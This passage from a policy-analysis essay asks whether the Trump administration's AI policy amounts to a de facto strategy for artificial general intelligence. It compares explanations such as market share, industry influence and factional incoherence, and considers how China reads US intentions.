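Kupor played down the divisions. He told Curi that everyone agreed with the president on the main point, that "we need to win". He said Trump's instructions were to avoid bottlenecks on innovation and keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward. Kupor opposed detailed legislation because, he argued, it would assume a fixed state of knowledge and soon be out of date. This is a fair criticism of rules that name particular techniques, but it is less convincing against Amodei's proposals, since evaluators inside a lab would learn about new developments as they happened.

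The Justice Department has a similarly named body, its own Super Intelligence Task Force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as coordinating civil and criminal enforcement within the department and serving as the department's main link to the White House force. Giella credits Clayton's group with the December 3 corporate guidance, but the Justice Department's announcement attributes the guidance to the department and its own task force, co-chaired by department official Stephen Weiss.

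Prosecutors will use the guidance to judge how well a company under investigation had controlled its AI. The guidance covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and Weiss urged all of them to limit their agents' permissions and welcome independent testing. The department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, according to Smalley. A lab could therefore follow the guidance fully without slowing the training of its next model.

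### A preference for speed without a stated goal

Officials took a position on the pace of AI. Trump treated the calls for caution as part of a conspiracy that helped China, and Kupor ruled out bottlenecks. A government with no view on pace could have told the labs they were free to slow down, or offered to enforce whatever schedule they agreed on.

There are other explanations for their refusal. The administration dislikes regulation in almost every industry, and Trump plainly dislikes Amodei. Officials may also have doubted that the labs were sincere, since a company can gain a reputation for responsibility by asking for a rule it expects the government to reject. These explanations account well for the refusal to legislate, but less well for the repeated demand to win, because officials could have turned the labs down without it.

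However, a government can care about speed without caring about AGI. Trump and Kupor both spoke of winning but did not say what the winner would have built. If the government had been racing to AGI, the labs' request would have been a natural occasion to explain, at least privately to the companies, why it could not wait. No account of such a conversation has appeared, and the reason Trump gave in public was China.

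On the priority test, officials put speed ahead of the caution the labs had asked for. This counts against the simplest form of indifference, in which Washington would not mind if progress slowed. But it fits a government that wants dominance in AI at least as well as one that wants AGI, because either would refuse to slow down while it thought a rival was close behind.

The government's approach also resembles the "umbrella" strategy that Mintzberg and Waters described, because it told the labs to win and let them decide what winning meant. Most of them had already chosen AGI or something close to it. Pressing them not to slow down probably brought AGI closer, whether or not anyone in government had chosen that goal.

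## How analysts explain the pattern

### AGI as the organizing goal

Refusing to let the labs slow down probably brought AGI closer, but analysts disagree about whether anyone in Washington wanted that. The AI Now Institute thinks AGI is shaping policy. It calls the government the labs' "chief enabler" and counts regulatory inaction among the government's tools, along with investment and executive authority. It also says that people who expect AGI to solve the hardest problems tend to give it "default priority" over everything else, and that this belief could influence officials who never declare AGI a goal. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he doubted that people could coordinate to stop climate change. By that reasoning, the country should build data centers faster and rely on AGI to address climate change.

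But Schmidt was not in government, and the officials who approved data centers mostly talked about jobs and China. The institute also treats talk of AGI largely as a sales pitch that keeps investors funding ever-larger models. This argument concerns the companies' influence at least as much as the government's aims.

The institute's comparison with the 1980s is more useful. The Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI. Officials hoped for new weapons and business opportunities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. Rivalry can therefore lead a government to pursue something like AGI. But the Reagan administration had a named, publicly funded program with its own goals, which it failed to meet.

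Jan Krikke, a journalist who has written a book about China's use of AI, stated the view more directly in a 2026 essay for Asia Times. He wrote that the United States is "increasingly organizing its artificial intelligence strategy" around AGI, a concept that nobody can clearly define. He argued that this concentrates resources on a handful of private labs, sometimes at the expense of adoption and workforce training. But he did not name a federal measure that had this effect, and the Action Plan covered adoption and training at length.

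In the Brookings Institution's *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist there, calls the United States "obsessed" with AGI. He cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centers, which is good evidence of what the companies want. On a June 2026 Brookings podcast with Chan, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, distinguished the companies from the government. He agreed that the labs were chasing AGI, but thought the race with China was mostly a "rationalization of policy" that Americans add after the fact.

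In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump's new federal name for AI takes him into a debate about whether AI will lead to utopia or disaster. The name suggests optimism, but it covers all existing AI, so it is poor evidence of Trump's goals.

The Biden administration more plausibly had an AGI strategy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key officials came to worry after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from building it first, and used chip controls to slow China down. That strategy was about AGI, but it relied mainly on denying China chips. A government can adopt such a strategy because it fears a rival's AGI, without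 having decided that it wants its own.

### Market share or no view at all

Trump's advisers have described a different goal. Sriram Krishnan told an Axios conference in September 2025 that winning meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested counting the tokens (small pieces of text) that each country's models process. David Sacks said he would call it winning if American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*.

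By Sacks's measure, the United States has won if American technology provides 80% of the world's computing power, even if nobody has built AGI, whereas an American lab could build AGI and the country would still fall well short if that share were only 40%.

Several outside analysts also read the policy as a contest for customers. The Action Plan treats the rest of the world as a market, according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a race to build the world's network of data centers, power plants and models. In that race, American firms face government-backed Chinese companies that offer cheaper chips and open models.

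An objection to this reading is that officials have not pursued market share consistently. Axios pointed out that the government took a cut of Nvidia's sales in China, which removed cash from a company whose share it wanted to increase. Dario Amodei argued at the same conference that selling chips to China was self-defeating because they would improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones. These criticisms are fair, but governments often pursue a goal badly, and neither decision looks more sensible if the goal was AGI.

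A stronger objection is that customers want capable models, so a government that seeks market share would want its labs to stay at the frontier, even if the frontier leads to AGI. This is partly right, but Edelman said that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because these cost 5% as much as American ones and do the job. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. When rivals are that close, price can matter more than a small lead in capability, so a government could gain market share without getting nearer to AGI.

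Nick Marsh thinks most officials have no view on AGI. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, he writes that almost nobody in government takes the companies seriously when they say they intend to build superintelligence. He estimated that in 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches understood what was happening. If he is right, the government's indifference came from not listening to the companies more than from a considered policy. His description was probably less accurate by September 2026. Senior officials had by then been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). But officials can worry about AI agents breaking into computer systems without having thought much about AGI.

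### Industry influence

Another explanation is that the industry's money and connections shape policy, so any AGI goal belongs to the labs and not the state. Transformer recounts that as early as 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of federal dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 letter to the White House. Samm Sacks, a China analyst at the think tank New America, called the technique an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

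Many of the officials came from the industry. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit the industry.

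Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. A later investigation by The Lever tied $50 million in contributions from technology leaders to the end of a major regulatory safeguard, according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

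Sacks told MeriTalk that Biden's officials had treated the spread of American chips as something dirty, when "diffusion, again, is how technology companies win". This defends the policy on its merits but doesn't answer the charge that he had a stake in it. It also shows how influence can work without anyone being bought, because an investor who has spent a career watching companies win markets may sincerely think that countries win in the same way.

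The donations are weaker evidence than the personal connections. The six companies provided about 2.5% of a $239 million fund, and donors did not always get what they wanted. Ten months after Altman's donation, officials ruled out federal guarantees for AI infrastructure. "The industry" is also too broad a category, because its members want different things. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wanted to stop those sales. Nvidia, which can sell its chips whether or not anyone builds AGI, got more of what it asked for.

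The events of September 2026 are harder to explain this way. The heads of four of the five main labs supported a slowdown, and Trump refused. If officials simply did what the labs wanted, they would at least have considered it. Industry influence can still explain the refusal if that influence came mainly from investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) links Trump's approach to All-In, the podcast that Sacks cohosts with other investors. An investor with shares in many AI companies would profit from fast growth and wide adoption, and may not care which company reaches AGI or whether any does.

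### No single strategy

Some accounts suggest that there is no strategy. Transformer calls Trump's approach "far less coherent" than Biden's and notes that his officials disagree about whether AGI is near. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was urging other countries to follow its lead on AI while its own officials were divided. A month later, Curi wrote that the job of Trump's new task force was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

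Dean Ball's account of drafting the Action Plan, in an interview with Statecraft, supports this view. He ran 20 to 40 agency reviews at once and asked each agency to approve only the parts that concerned it. Agencies saw the whole document only at the last minute. He called the result a collection of "many different intellectual entrepreneurial ventures". He also said that the White House chief of staff could rarely look more than about ten days ahead, and that the Trump White House, unlike Biden's, generally left chip export rules to the Commerce Department. It would be hard to run a secret AGI strategy this way, since most of the people carrying it out would not know about it.

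A divided government has still produced a fairly consistent pattern. Basu calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley a marriage of convenience that has proved remarkably durable. The factions argue about guardrails and chip exports, but hardly anyone in either camp has opposed faster permits or more electricity for data centers. People with different aims can agree on the same measures, and Ball made a similar point when he advised policy entrepreneurs to look for unusual mixes of coalitions. The claim that there is no single strategy therefore fits the record well if it means only that the factions lack a shared goal.

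Marsh's post describes where such a pattern could lead. He sorts possible routes to AGI into four "plans", although the last two could happen without anyone choosing them.

| Plan | Who leads | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under an international agreement to slow down | Negotiates the agreement, chiefly with China, and checks compliance |
| B | The US government, without an agreement | Builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on making AI safe |
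| C | One or more companies with some concern for safety | Has limited involvement |
| D | Companies racing one another, with a leader unconcerned about safety | Has very limited oversight, if any |

Marsh considers C and D the most likely and A the least. Delegated pursuit would fall between B and D, because officials would want AGI but leave the work to companies.

### How the pattern looks from China

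Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told one gathering that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The participant was objecting to the plan's stated aim. Publishing that aim had already weakened the Chinese advocates of caution, so it hardly mattered whether Americans also had an unstated aim of reaching AGI.

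Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that talk of a race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Beijing's actions suggest a different concern, dependence on American technology. By September 2025 it had told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which Axios read as a sign that it took the argument about dependence seriously. CSIS reports that while the two governments were arranging talks on AI in 2026, Xi gave a speech presenting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. Both are sensible responses to a rival that wants the world to run on its technology. These few examples come from American publications, so they are weak evidence of how China's leaders as a whole see American intentions.

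AGI plays a small part in China's plans. Its AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said that AGI was not driving Communist Party policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. Chinese officials who see AI this way may assume that Washington does too, and view the American buildout as industrial policy.

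But they could not safely rely on that assumption. A military planner in Beijing who sees a ten-gigawatt campus going up in Ohio, and reads that OpenAI will use it for frontier training, cannot tell whether American officials approved it for AGI, jobs or a trade deal with Japan. The planner therefore has to prepare for what the campus could produce. Marsh similarly thinks the risk that China would react with force is not much lower, and may be no lower, in a race led by companies than in one led by the US government.

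Motive would matter more in negotiations. A government that wanted market share could accept a verified limit on the largest training runs and keep selling its existing models, but accepting that limit would mean giving up the main goal, at least for a while, if the government wanted AGI.

### Intended and foreseen effects

Analysts who argue that the US has a de facto AGI strategy usually start from the claim that a policy will foreseeably speed up AGI and conclude that the policy aims at AGI. Ethics and criminal law have long distinguished what people intend from what they only expect to happen. A dentist expects drilling to hurt but does not aim to cause pain. The dentist has not failed if the patient feels nothing, and would use a painless drill if it cost the same.

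Trump at least had reason to foresee the effect. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay reposted by Vandenbroeck, reports that days before Trump's second inauguration, Altman told him that AGI would arrive during his term and that Washington needed to prepare. Trump may have doubted this, since Altman was also looking for support, but he helped the labs after they had told him what they were trying to build.

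The same essay shows that people can foresee that a policy will speed up AGI without intending to build it. It argues that chasing AGI is a mistake and that the country should concentrate on adoption. (Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) summarized what appears to be the same argument.) Yet it also supports research funding and more power infrastructure, and it acknowledges that some of the best policies for American leadership will "hasten the arrival of more advanced systems".

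The dentist example suggests two better questions. One is whether officials would think their policy had failed if AGI never arrived. By the measures Sacks and Krishnan gave, they would not. The administration also kept its policies in August 2025, when both advisers were saying that the fast route to AGI had not appeared.

The other question is whether officials would take the benefits of AI without the progress toward AGI if they could. To find out, Marsh wants the government to fund equipment that would let a data center run approved models but prevent it from training new ones. Suppose engineers got this to work for $500 million, or 1% of the cost of a $50 billion campus. A government that wanted adoption but feared AGI would probably pay, while one that wanted AGI would refuse the equipment even if it were free, at least at the labs' largest sites. A government indifferent to AGI would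 see no reason to spend the money. The equipment still needs research, so no official has had to make this choice.

An important objection to treating AGI as a side effect is that an official who wants AI to do most paid work, for the sake of growth, already wants AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. But most officials have asked for less. The Action Plan promised AI that complements workers, and a government can reach 80% of global computing power with systems that still need people to direct them. The objection would apply to an official who said the goal was to replace most human work, and that statement would be much better evidence of an AGI strategy than another data center permit.

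### When the difference matters

People can be responsible for a danger they did not intend, as a driver who speeds past a school is. After Trump's September 2026 accord with the AI industry, Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that neither Trump nor the AI leaders would have "plausible deniability" if things went wrong. Kelly (2025) had already argued in October 2025, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, that the plan made it more likely that AGI would emerge before its developers were ready to contain it. Even officials who disagreed with such warnings cannot say that nobody gave them.

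Whether officials intend to pursue AGI changes what Congress should ask. If they do, lawmakers can ask why the country should want it, who would control it and what would count as success. If officials merely expect the labs to try, those questions are for the companies to answer, and Congress should ask the officials what precautions they have taken. An official who denies having an AGI policy avoids the first set of questions but has a harder time with the second, because not trying to build AGI does not explain a lack of preparation for it.

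The difference also affects safeguards. A government that planned for AGI would have a reason to protect the labs' models from theft, follow their internal progress and decide in advance when to stop. A government concerned only with today's products would tend to respond to particular dangers as they appeared, as officials did with hacking in 2026. Marsh argues on these grounds that deep government involvement, even in a race with China, would be safer than leaving the race to the companies. But he also warns that it would concentrate power, since leaders could cite national security as a reason to keep the best models for themselves.

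The difference between delegating the task and having no plan would matter most if a lab built AGI. Officials who had delegated it would presumably have thought about access, ownership and military use, even if they had kept their plans secret. Without such a plan, officials would have to improvise, perhaps with export controls or emergency powers designed for other purposes. They might also not know when to begin. Edelman doubts that anyone will get "some big memo" announcing AGI, and says there is a case that a form of it already exists. Without an agreed test or regular reports from the labs, the government could find out months late.
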